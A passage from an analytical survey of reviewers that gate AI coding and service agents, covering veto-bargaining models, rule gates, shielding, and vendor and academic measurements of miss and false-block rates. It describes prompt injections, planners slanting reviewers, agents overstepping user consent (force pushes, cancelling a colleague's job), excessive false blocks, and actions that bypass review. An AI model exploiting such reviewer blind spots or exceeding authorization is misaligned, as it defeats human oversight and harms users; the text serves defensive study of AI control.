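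| Reviewer may only refuse, and a human with ideal 4 may allow what it refused | 2 × 4 − 0 | 8 |

The right to amend brings the result three branches closer to what the reviewer wants. The last row follows *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), which adds a player that can override the veto, as the US Congress can override the president. Here the human accepts up to 8 branches, so the planner can propose 8 and disregard the reviewer. The human is no better off than if the planner did nothing, because 8 is four too many and zero is four too few. The planner can bypass the reviewer this way only if the human would accept more branches than the reviewer would. A human whose ideal was 2 would accept no more than 4, and the result would stay at 6.

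These numbers may not fully apply to AI agents, because Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer has no control over the fallback, and an AI planner often does. Their main result is that a worse fallback gives the proposer more power. If stopping now were as bad as −2 on the scale, the reviewer would accept up to 8. A planner that has already moved half the files in a project accidentally puts the reviewer in this position, since refusing the other half may leave the project broken. Designers can protect the reviewer by making work easy to undo and by having the reviewer check the plan before work starts.

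The reviewer in the model also accepts any plan that is no worse than doing nothing. A designer can instead tell an AI reviewer to refuse any plan that goes beyond what the user authorized. If the user authorized three branches, the reviewer will refuse six, and a planner that knows this will propose three. A fixed standard can therefore have the same effect as a right to amend, without letting the reviewer write any part of the plan. But it also blocks four and five, which the reviewer would prefer to doing nothing.

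The planner may not know what the reviewer will refuse, either. Cameron and McCarty point out that with full knowledge, no veto would ever occur, because the planner would never propose something that was bound to fail. The frequency of vetoes is therefore no measure of their power. Codex's reviewer refused only 7 of 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, which could mean that the reviewer is weak or that the planner rarely asks for anything objectionable.

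Vetoes occur once the planner has to guess what the reviewer will accept. Suppose the planner thinks the reviewer's ideal is either 3 or 4.5. It can propose 6, which the reviewer would accept in either case, or 9, which the reviewer would accept only if its ideal is 4.5. Proposing 9 is better for the planner on average if the chance that the ideal is 3 is below one third.

A planner that is unsure of the reviewer's ideal may also offer a choice. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) worked out the planner's best strategy when it can present a menu instead of a single proposal. If the reviewer's ideal is more likely to lie near doing nothing than near the planner's own ideal, the planner may do best to offer every option between doing nothing and its own ideal. A reviewer whose ideal is 3 then picks 3. Under other conditions, the planner does best to offer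 only its own ideal and risk a veto. A designer can require the planner to submit several plans whether or not the planner would benefit from offering a menu.

Finally, Romer and Rosenthal's model allows only one vote, while an AI planner whose plan is refused usually tries again. If the planner knows the reviewer's preferences, being able to try again makes no difference by itself. Cameron and McCarty report Primo's proof that the planner proposes the same plan in every round in this case.

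If the planner does not know the reviewer's preferences, it learns about them from each refusal. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, the economists Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) found that this can favour either side. In some equilibria, the planner starts with a high proposal and lowers it quickly, until most reviewers get nearly what they want. In others, it starts with a low one. Suppose the reviewer's ideal is either 4 or 7. The planner first proposes about 4, which the stricter reviewer accepts. The more permissive one refuses, since it likes 10 about as well as 4, and the refusal reveals its type. The planner then proposes 10 and makes no further concessions. If the permissive reviewer is likely enough (more than two thirds, in this example), the planner does better this way than by proposing 8, which either reviewer would accept.

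All of this applies only if the planner estimates how much the reviewer will tolerate and proposes exactly that much. Pressure to finish tasks may push planners to do this, but a planner that has merely misread a vague request isn't bargaining, and may need only a refusal with a reason. The gain from amendment also depends on the reviewer being able to write its preferred plan, which Fuad Ali's reviewers mostly could not do on the spatial tasks.

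### Team of Rivals: absolute vetoes without the power to rewrite

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built a financial analysis system with more than 50 specialized agents, in which critics can refuse work but not rewrite it. A planner states the acceptance criteria before any work begins, and the user approves both the plan and the criteria. Other agents write and run the code, and critics judge the results against the criteria, so their vetoes are based largely on grounds stated in advance. When a critic refuses work, the agents that produced it try again under the same plan. If they keep failing, the system asks the user to replan. Separate critics review the code, charts and final output, and each has its own veto.

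In one session, the system matched nine invoices against an expense report. The code critic found that the extracted data lacked invoice numbers for one vendor, dates for another and dollar totals for a third. It refused the work until the writers had fixed the extraction, which took four attempts for the first vendor and two for each of the others. Without those refusals, the later steps would have run with the values missing, given no error message and produced a plausible but wrong match rate.

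The evaluation covers 522 sessions with real users:

| What happened | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed the critics at the first attempt | 130 |
| Resolved after the code critic intervened | 337 |
| Resolved after the chart critic intervened | 7 |
| Resolved after the output critic intervened | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues claim that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. Their figure of 92.1% is the share of all sessions that users did not reject, including 130 with nothing to intercept. Critics intervened in 392 sessions, and users did not reject 351 of those, or 89.5%. Both figures count a session as a success if the user failed to notice a mistake.

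The larger gap in the evaluation is false blocks, where the reviewer refuses correct work. The evaluation counts all 392 interventions as responses to real errors, which gives an error rate of 75% before review. But nobody checked whether the refused work was wrong, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this. They argue that a mistaken refusal corrects itself because later attempts are eventually approved. That limits the harm to the user, but the customer still pays for the extra attempts, and Ali's and Vasudev's results suggest that a second attempt at correct work can come out worse.

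Retries took 38.6% of the credits that customers paid for those 392 sessions, and 21.8% of the active processing time. Both figures count only what happened after the first attempt, so they leave out the critics' first review. They also exclude the 130 sessions that passed at once, and including those would lower the average. The 109 sessions that needed six or more extra attempts used 68% of the retry credits.

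Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, who work for the company that built the system, also compared its team of agents with a single model on one reconciliation task. The single model found the right discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials and took one to two minutes, while the team of agents found it in 18 of 20 and took 4.2 minutes. With so few trials, chance could account for the gap, and the team differed from the single model in many ways besides its vetoes.

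The study did not test a version in which the critics voted, and no two critics disagreed in the 522 sessions, so the results cannot show that absolute vetoes work better than voting. It also did not test letting the code critic repair an extraction itself, which might have reduced the number of retries, or increased it if the critic was worse at programming than the writer.

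## How reviewers decide and how often they are wrong

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues could not say how many of their critics' refusals were correct, and few teams can say this about their own reviewers. It is easiest to determine when the reviewer is a fixed rule, since anyone can check the rule against each case. Engineers of aircraft and industrial plants sometimes go further and prove that a controller cannot make certain errors. Most reviewers of AI agents are language models, so developers have to estimate their error rates from test sets.

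### Fixed rules

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested fixed rules on a simulated airline service desk from τ²-bench, a public set of tasks for AI agents. The agent answers customers and changes booking records. It is instructed to follow the airline's written policy, but its tools do not enforce that policy. If the agent cancels a booking in violation of the policy, the tool carries out the cancellation and reports no error. When the agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, 78% of the observed failures were silent in this way.

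Reddy and colleagues put gates in front of the tools. Each gate is a function

*g*(tool, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

that encodes one rule of the policy. When the agent asks to cancel a booking, the gate looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. It then allows the cancellation or rejects it with a reason. The gate calls no model, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, whatever the customer claims. In one task, the customer gives a false time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16.

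Four gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, over 50 tasks with five runs each. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. With the newer GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. However, Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and the confidence interval for the gain nearly included zero.

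They also compared each refusal with the benchmark's correct solution, for the four gates and a fifth that they tried but left out:

| Rule | Refusals | Correct refusals | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Respect the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic-economy rule (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
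| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The last column gives each rule's precision, the share of its refusals that were right. A faulty rule repeats its mistake every time, and the baggage rule was wrong in 40 of 42 refusals. Only removing the cancellation rule lowered the success rate. Removing the passenger rule appeared to raise it by 4 points even though that rule was never wrong, so differences of that size may be chance.

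If a gate's own code crashes, it fails open, meaning it lets the request through. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid adding false blocks, but a team worried about irreversible damage would want a crashed gate to block the request. They also wrote and tested the rules on the same tasks, which may make the results look better than they should. In a second domain, a shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, the gates did not help. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the range of chance, largely because a faulty gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

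Coding agents come with cruder rules, such as lists of permitted or forbidden commands. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched such settings on and off in six coding agents, over 2,500 runs of tasks with hostile material planted in them. Cutting off the network reduced the share of successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task completion fell by 24.5 points because the legitimate work needed the network too. Both kinds of command list reduced successful attacks, with task completion falling slightly under lists of permitted commands and rising slightly under lists of forbidden ones. Either kind can leave open another way to perform the same operation.

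Rules like these work when the records contain the answer. In the branch example, a rule can check whether a branch holds changes that the main code lacks, but not whether the user meant to include branches on the server when they said "old branches".

### Controllers with a proof behind them

Control engineers have long had to use components that nobody can verify. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a patient who operates a morphine pump after surgery. No one can certify the patient, yet the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

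Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A verified decision module checks what each command from the complex controller would do. If the command might lead to instability, the module rejects it and the simple controller takes over. Otherwise the command runs, even if nobody can tell whether it was the best one.

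Sorting a list illustrates the division of labour. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The system lets the fast program reorder the list but not add, change or remove items, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and usually quick. This works because checking that a list is sorted is far easier than sorting it, so the reviewer can be much simpler than the planner. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second controller derived from the 747's. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle.

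The switch to the simple controller must happen before anything goes wrong. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues call the states in which the simple controller is proven safe the *recoverable region*. A command that would take the system out of this region brings it too close to danger, even if the system is still working normally.

*Shielding* applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute in advance which actions are safe in each state, so that the agent can experiment without causing an accident. In their example, the agent tries to save energy while controlling the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the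 valve is open. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds.

The shield has to assume the worst about the flows. In whole litres, its two main limits come out like this:

- **Opening the valve.** Up to 3 × 2 = 6 litres may flow in before the agent can close it again, possibly with nothing flowing out. From 93 litres, the tank reaches 99 at most. From 94, it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93.
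- **Closing the valve.** Up to 3 × 1 = 3 litres may flow out before the agent can open it again. From 4 litres, at least 1 remains. From 3, the tank could run dry, so the shield forbids closing the valve below 4.

The shield also forces a change when waiting one more second could empty or overfill the tank. Otherwise it does not restrict the agent.

For more complicated systems, software finds these limits by treating the problem as a game. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then responds in any way that the engineers' model allows. Let *W* be the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, however the environment responds. In state *s*, the shield allows

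{ *a* : every state that *a* can lead to from *s* is in *W* }.

The tank's game has 602 states. The definition of *W* ensures that the agent always has at least one allowed action, so the shield never causes a deadlock. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some behaviour consistent with the model could then force a violation. So a shield has no misses and no avoidable false blocks when judged against its own model.

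A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses, or it can check the agent's choice and replace an unsafe one. In the second design, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. This limits the damage a replacement can do, because the replacement follows the agent's ranking.

The guarantee holds only while the real system behaves as the model allows, and nobody has such a model of a coding agent's surroundings, which include other people's scripts, remote servers and colleagues changing the same files. A cautious model would have to assume that an unfamiliar script can do anything, so the shield would forbid nearly every script. Engineers would also have to define an unsafe state, which can depend on what the user wanted. If ten branches are missing from a server, that could be a disaster or exactly what the user asked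 for. But a coding agent, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop safely.

Some systems try to keep the agent within a recoverable region without proving that it stays there. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of tool calls that would undo a proposed change to data, and vetoes the change if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80. On the airline tasks, the average reward of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.351 to 0.462, a gain of about twice its standard error. But whether a change can be undone is only a rough guide to whether it is allowed, because a customer may well want a cancellation that nobody can undo.

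### Language models

To decide whether "clean up old branches" covers a particular deletion, a reviewer has to interpret the sentence, which is why Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use a language model. Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages, which Anthropic describes as follows:

1. The software assembles a prompt from a fixed template, the record of the session and three lists: what the organization trusts, what to block and which exceptions to allow.
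2. The model answers with a single token (a word or part of one), yes or no to blocking, without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the answer is no, the action runs.
4. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same prompt with a new final instruction that asks for careful reasoning. It checks the action against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorized.
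5. The second verdict decides. The action runs, or the planner receives a refusal.

Most actions need only one token of output. When the second stage runs, the software can reuse most of the computation from the first, because the two prompts differ only at the end.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
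| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, so it lowers false blocks and raises misses. It removed about 95% of the false blocks and raised the miss rate on real cases by about 10 percentage points.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (the pull request) as approval for a force push, which overwrites the history on the server, even though the user had not asked for one. It could also wrongly treat the user's approval of a similar earlier action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its current rules require specific consent, so telling the planner "you can force-push" does not authorize a force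 push unless the user also names the branch.

Anthropic's block list has become very detailed. For example, the reviewer should block the planner from amending a commit made before the session, but may let it reword the message of a commit it made itself. These rules closely resemble the airline gates, except that they are applied by a language model, which may misapply them. A few are close to absolute. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, for instance, even if the user requests it.

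In April, Codex used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting as its reviewer. The reviewer assesses the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action, and it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly asked for. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at both spotting risk and inferring intent.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a small reviewer model that can investigate before it decides. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that runs a script, which the reviewer can check by reading the script. They also found that less reasoning did not always make the reviewer faster. A model that struggled with the policy could spend longer reaching a worse answer.

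To test the reviewer, Gomes and McPeak took about 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions, removed repeated actions and labelled the remaining 6,122. They added synthetic cases in which the agent read secrets, touched production data or followed untrusted instructions, because real sessions contain too few of these. Whenever they changed the policy's categories, they had to relabel or rebuild the test set, since an action that was acceptable under the old policy might not be under the new one.

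Gomes and McPeak also ran cases repeatedly and found that the verdict on some of them flipped between runs, for instance with six approvals and four refusals. They usually took this as a sign that the instructions were vague, and tightened them. Flipping also makes a test that runs each case only once less reliable, because it may record the same case as right one day and wrong the next.

Verdicts can shift for another reason when one prompt asks for both a risk estimate and a decision. The estimate should depend on the evidence, and the costs of error should affect only the decision. If accepting a bad patch costs *k* times as much as rejecting a good one, and *p* is the chance that the patch is bad, the reviewer should accept when

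*k p* < 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* < 1/(*k* + 1).

If wrongly approving a patch costs as much as wrongly rejecting one, a reviewer should reject any patch with more than a 50% chance of failing. If wrongly approving costs 10 times as much, the limit drops to about 9%. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) gave four AI code reviewers 720 patches, half of which had failed their tests. When they changed only the costs in the prompt, from equal to 10 to 1, the reviewers' stated probabilities of failure moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Under the 10-to-1 prompt, all four reviewers did worse than if they had rejected every patch.

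Kudum and colleagues then asked for the probability without mentioning costs, combined it with a separate monitor's score, and applied the threshold in code. At equal costs, this accepted 58–68% of patches and reduced losses compared with using the reviewers' calibrated scores alone. At a cost ratio of 10 to 1, it accepted none, because no patch looked safe enough. Applying the threshold in code made the decisions consistent, but it could not make up for evidence missing from the estimates.

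### What the vendors measured

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have each published figures for their own reviewers:

| Reviewer | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 0.4% false blocks |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% missed |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
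| Claude Code, August 2026 | One planted dangerous command in each of 1,053 test sessions | 11% missed |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |
| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 90.3% caught, 9.7% missed |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% caught, 0.7% missed |
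| Codex, April 2026 | MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% of runs caught |
| Cursor, undated | Reviewed actions in normal use | About 4% refused, no miss rate given |

This table does not establish that Codex's reviewer misses fewer cases of overstepping than Claude Code's. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later, while OpenAI generated its cases. Real cases may be subtler, though Anthropic's set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. The set is also small. Its 17% miss rate represents about 9 of the 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%.

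The definition of harm matters just as much. OpenAI's 99.3% covers only *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in material the planner reads that aim to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included every category, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer allowed the additional cases mostly because it rated them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, many of the decisions counted as misses were correct.

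The MonitoringBench figure counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it, even a harmless one. If each run contained three harmful actions and the reviewer caught each one independently with a probability of 66%, it would catch 1 − 0.34³ ≈ 96% of runs while missing about a third of the harmful actions.

OpenAI calculates its approval rate using users' earlier decisions as the standard. The reviewer refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved, but some of these refusals may not be false blocks, because users may have approved something harmful without reading it. Cursor's 4% is the share of reviewed actions that its reviewer refuses, rightly or wrongly, so it isn't an error rate.

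Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides the closest thing to an outside check on Claude Code's reviewer, although Anthropic reported the results. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Starting from a 12% miss rate, this gives 0.5 × 12 + 0.02 × 88 ≈ 7.8%, close to the 7% that Anthropic reports for the shared and unseen attacks together. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

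The 11% in the table comes from a study that also tested people. Partway through a coding session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 such commands. The March figures describe a reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try the same 72 prompt injections on Claude Code and Codex, ten times each. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Most of that difference came from the planners. With no reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's review mode therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while Claude Code's reviewer had almost nothing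 to stop. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Rates of harm were higher in an academic comparison. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode, on 682 coding tasks that each had a specific way to go wrong. Between 14.8% and 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a report of what the command did. With Caper, 6.7% ended in harm. On a second set of tasks, in which the damage was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 7.8% for Caper and at least 35.3% for the others. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

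These figures are shares of tasks, so they depend on the planner as well as the reviewer. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result applies to Anthropic's design but not to the product its customers use.

### A filter trained on other data

A reviewer can score well on its own test set and still do badly when it reviews an agent's actions. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's actions with fixed rules, a small trained classifier and then a language model. The classifier, trained on about 16,000 examples of prompt-injection text, labelled 98.8% of the held-out examples correctly.

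Fokou then let it review every type of action. The full system blocked all 280 harmful test actions, but also 18 of 50 ordinary ones, a false-block rate of 36%. The classifier wrongly blocked 14 of the 18, and the language model blocked the other 4. The classifier labelled routine file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as injections with a confidence of 1.00. Its training examples were passages of text written to manipulate a model, whereas an agent's file write is a structured request that may contain code or configuration, and the confidence score did not reflect this difference.

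By default, Parallax skips the classifier for seven types of action and sends them directly to the language model. In that configuration, the system blocked 277 of the 280 harmful actions (98.9%) and none of the 50 ordinary ones. Both numbers are probably too favourable. Fokou found gaps during testing and added rules to close them before recording the final results. With no false blocks in 50 trials, the true false-block rate could still be as high as about 6%, which is 15 times the rate Anthropic measured on real traffic.

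### When harmful actions are rare

Even a false-block rate of 0.4% produces mostly mistaken refusals if nearly every action is harmless. Suppose 10,000 actions reach a reviewer and 10 of them are harmful. With Anthropic's rates for both stages:

- The reviewer catches 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 harmful actions and misses 1.7.
- It also refuses 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones.
- Of about 48 refusals, 8.3 are right, or roughly one in six.

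In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

share of refusals that are right = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*) *f*].

The result depends heavily on *b*, which no vendor has published:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
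| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

With 10 harmful actions, a reviewer that caught all of them would raise the last figure only from 17% to 20%. Halving the false-block rate instead would raise it to 29%.

It is hard to judge a reviewer by how often it refuses, because false refusals alone could account for the rate. The payroll company Gusto found a refusal in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10% chance of a refusal even if the planner never attempts anything harmful. False refusals could also explain the seven refusals among 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot. Codex's reviewer refuses 0.9% of requests that users had approved, and at that rate it would refuse about 6.5 of 720 harmless requests.

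However, a mistaken refusal usually does little harm. Anthropic estimates that it makes the planner retry once. In the example with 10 harmful actions, the reviewer prevents 8.3 of them and causes 40 retries. It is therefore worth having if the average harmful action does more damage than about five retries, and deleting a production database does far more.

By the same arithmetic, using the first stage alone would catch one more of the 10 harmful actions and refuse about 810 more harmless ones. That is worth it only if a miss is as bad as nearly 800 false alarms. This is true of only a few commands, and a team can write deny rules for those, which have no second stage that could overturn a refusal.

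## What the reviewer can and cannot see

A reviewer usually has much less information than the planner whose actions it judges. Designers withhold some material because it could mislead the reviewer. Some actions never reach the reviewer at all. Some harm is visible only when several steps, or the work of several agents, are considered together, but the reviewer judges one action at a time.

### What each product gives its reviewer

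| Reviewer | What it receives | What it does not receive | Can it look things up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user's messages, the planner's tool calls (except read-only lookups) and the project's instruction file | The planner's prose and the results of its tool calls | No, but the software adds some facts |
| Codex | A compact transcript: the user's messages, the planner's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs | The planner's hidden reasoning | Yes, with read-only checks, which it rarely makes |
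| Chrome | A description of the proposed action | Unfiltered text from web pages | No |
| Cursor | The proposed action and its context | Not stated | Yes, it can open and search files |

The Claude Code row follows Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation as of late November and describes the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead.

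### Why designers hide things from the reviewer

Anthropic removed the planner's prose from the reviewer's input so that the planner could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The planner might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the planner had created the branches itself, and the reviewer might believe it.

The results of tool calls are also a risk because they include web pages and files from strangers, where an attacker can plant instructions. Suppose the planner reads a file with instructions to send the project's passwords to a web address, and then tries to do so. The reviewer doesn't need the file to see that the user never asked for this. Chrome's critic works without page text for the same reason. Parker concedes that this leaves the critic with less context, but argues that approving or rejecting one action is simpler than planning.

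The planner still reads the hostile text, so Claude Code has a separate check that scans tool results and adds a warning when something looks like a planted instruction. An attack succeeds only if it misleads the planner despite that warning and the resulting action looks authorized to a reviewer that never read the text.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent listed the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the closest name and tried to cancel it. The tool call contains little more than a job number. Without the listing, the reviewer can't tell whether the number belongs to the user's job or a colleague's, or whether the planner made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted instructions.

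Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs on its set of real overstepping cases. Adding the planner's prose and the tool results made the reviewer worse, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the planner's framing more influence. Showing only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The evidence is fairly thin because the set has only 52 cases, Anthropic gives no figures for these variants, and it added the prose and tool results together, so we can't tell which of them made the reviewer worse.

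Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as the check for unsaved changes and whether the destination of a push is public. This information comes from the software, not the planner. Developers can also attach their own notes to a tool result for the reviewer to read. The planner has little chance to slant either kind of information.

Codex's reviewer can trace a job number to the listing it came from, but it also reads text that the planner or an outsider wrote. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, but not whether hiding more from it would have helped.

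### Reviewing the changes or the whole repository

OpenAI found that more context helped AI code reviewers. Most earlier reviewers received only the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't see how the change affects the rest of the program. For example, if a change renames a function, the diff may look correct while three other files still call the function by its old name.

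In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) had experienced engineers judge AI review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms, and a model trained specifically for review did better still. The tests combined repository access with running code, so they don't show how much each contributed. In normal use at OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, though the comments they ignored may still have been right.

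This is compatible with Anthropic's result because the two reviewers answer different questions. A code reviewer judges whether a change breaks a program, and the evidence for that is in the repository. A reviewer at a gate judges whether the user agreed to a deletion, which depends on what the user said, and much of the extra text in a longer transcript is the planner's own account. A misled code reviewer also does less harm, because a developer reads its comment and decides what to do, whereas approval at a gate runs the command.

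Even the whole repository doesn't show a reviewer what the developer wanted. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that a reviewer often lacks the full environment too, and has to make calculated guesses.

### Showing the reviewer what a command did

Sometimes the reviewer cannot tell from either the conversation or the command that an action is harmful. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, whose effect depends on the project's Makefile. In one project the command deletes only the build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history.

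The Caper system therefore bases the decision on a trial run in a sandbox. An experiment tested which information mattered by varying what the same reviewer model received on the 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command.

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
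| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The dialogue made the reviewer more suspicious of everything. The reviewer could tell a dangerous task from its twin only when it had the observed effects. Once it had them, adding the dialogue brought no benefit, and harm was higher, at about 8 tasks with the dialogue compared with 1 without it.

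In these tasks a hidden tool destroyed a file that nobody had asked it to touch, so knowing the effects was almost enough to judge the action. It would help much less in the branch example, where the reviewer may know exactly which branches will be deleted but not whether the user wants that. A trial run also can't safely delete anything on a shared server. Caper disconnects the sandbox from the network, so it can report only that the command tried to connect.

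### Actions that never reach the reviewer

Giving a reviewer better information doesn't help with actions that skip review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because, with its default settings, most of the harms in their tests would happen inside the sandbox, where its reviewer doesn't check actions. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

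In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues) measured the effect of such gaps with AmPermBench, a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode. Its 128 prompts cover four kinds of maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each kind has 32 prompts, one for each combination of four levels of vagueness, four of breadth and two of risk. The vaguest prompts are worded like "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention." The broadest cover a range of tickets, and the riskier half involve production systems or other shared resources.

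An answer key lists what the planner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may change for each prompt. The simulated systems also contain similar items that the planner must leave alone, such as someone else's job for the same ticket. The planner attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labelled each one by comparing it with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

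| Actions | Outside the key | Of these, allowed | Within the key | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the reviewer | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 that did not | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The 93 unreviewed actions, 36.8% of the total, were file edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code exempts. If *c* is the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer and *m* is its miss rate on those, then

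overall miss rate = 1 − *c*(1 − *m*).

Here *c* is 91/142, or 64.1%, so the overall rate is 1 − 0.641 × 0.297 ≈ 81%. A perfect reviewer would still have missed 35.9%.

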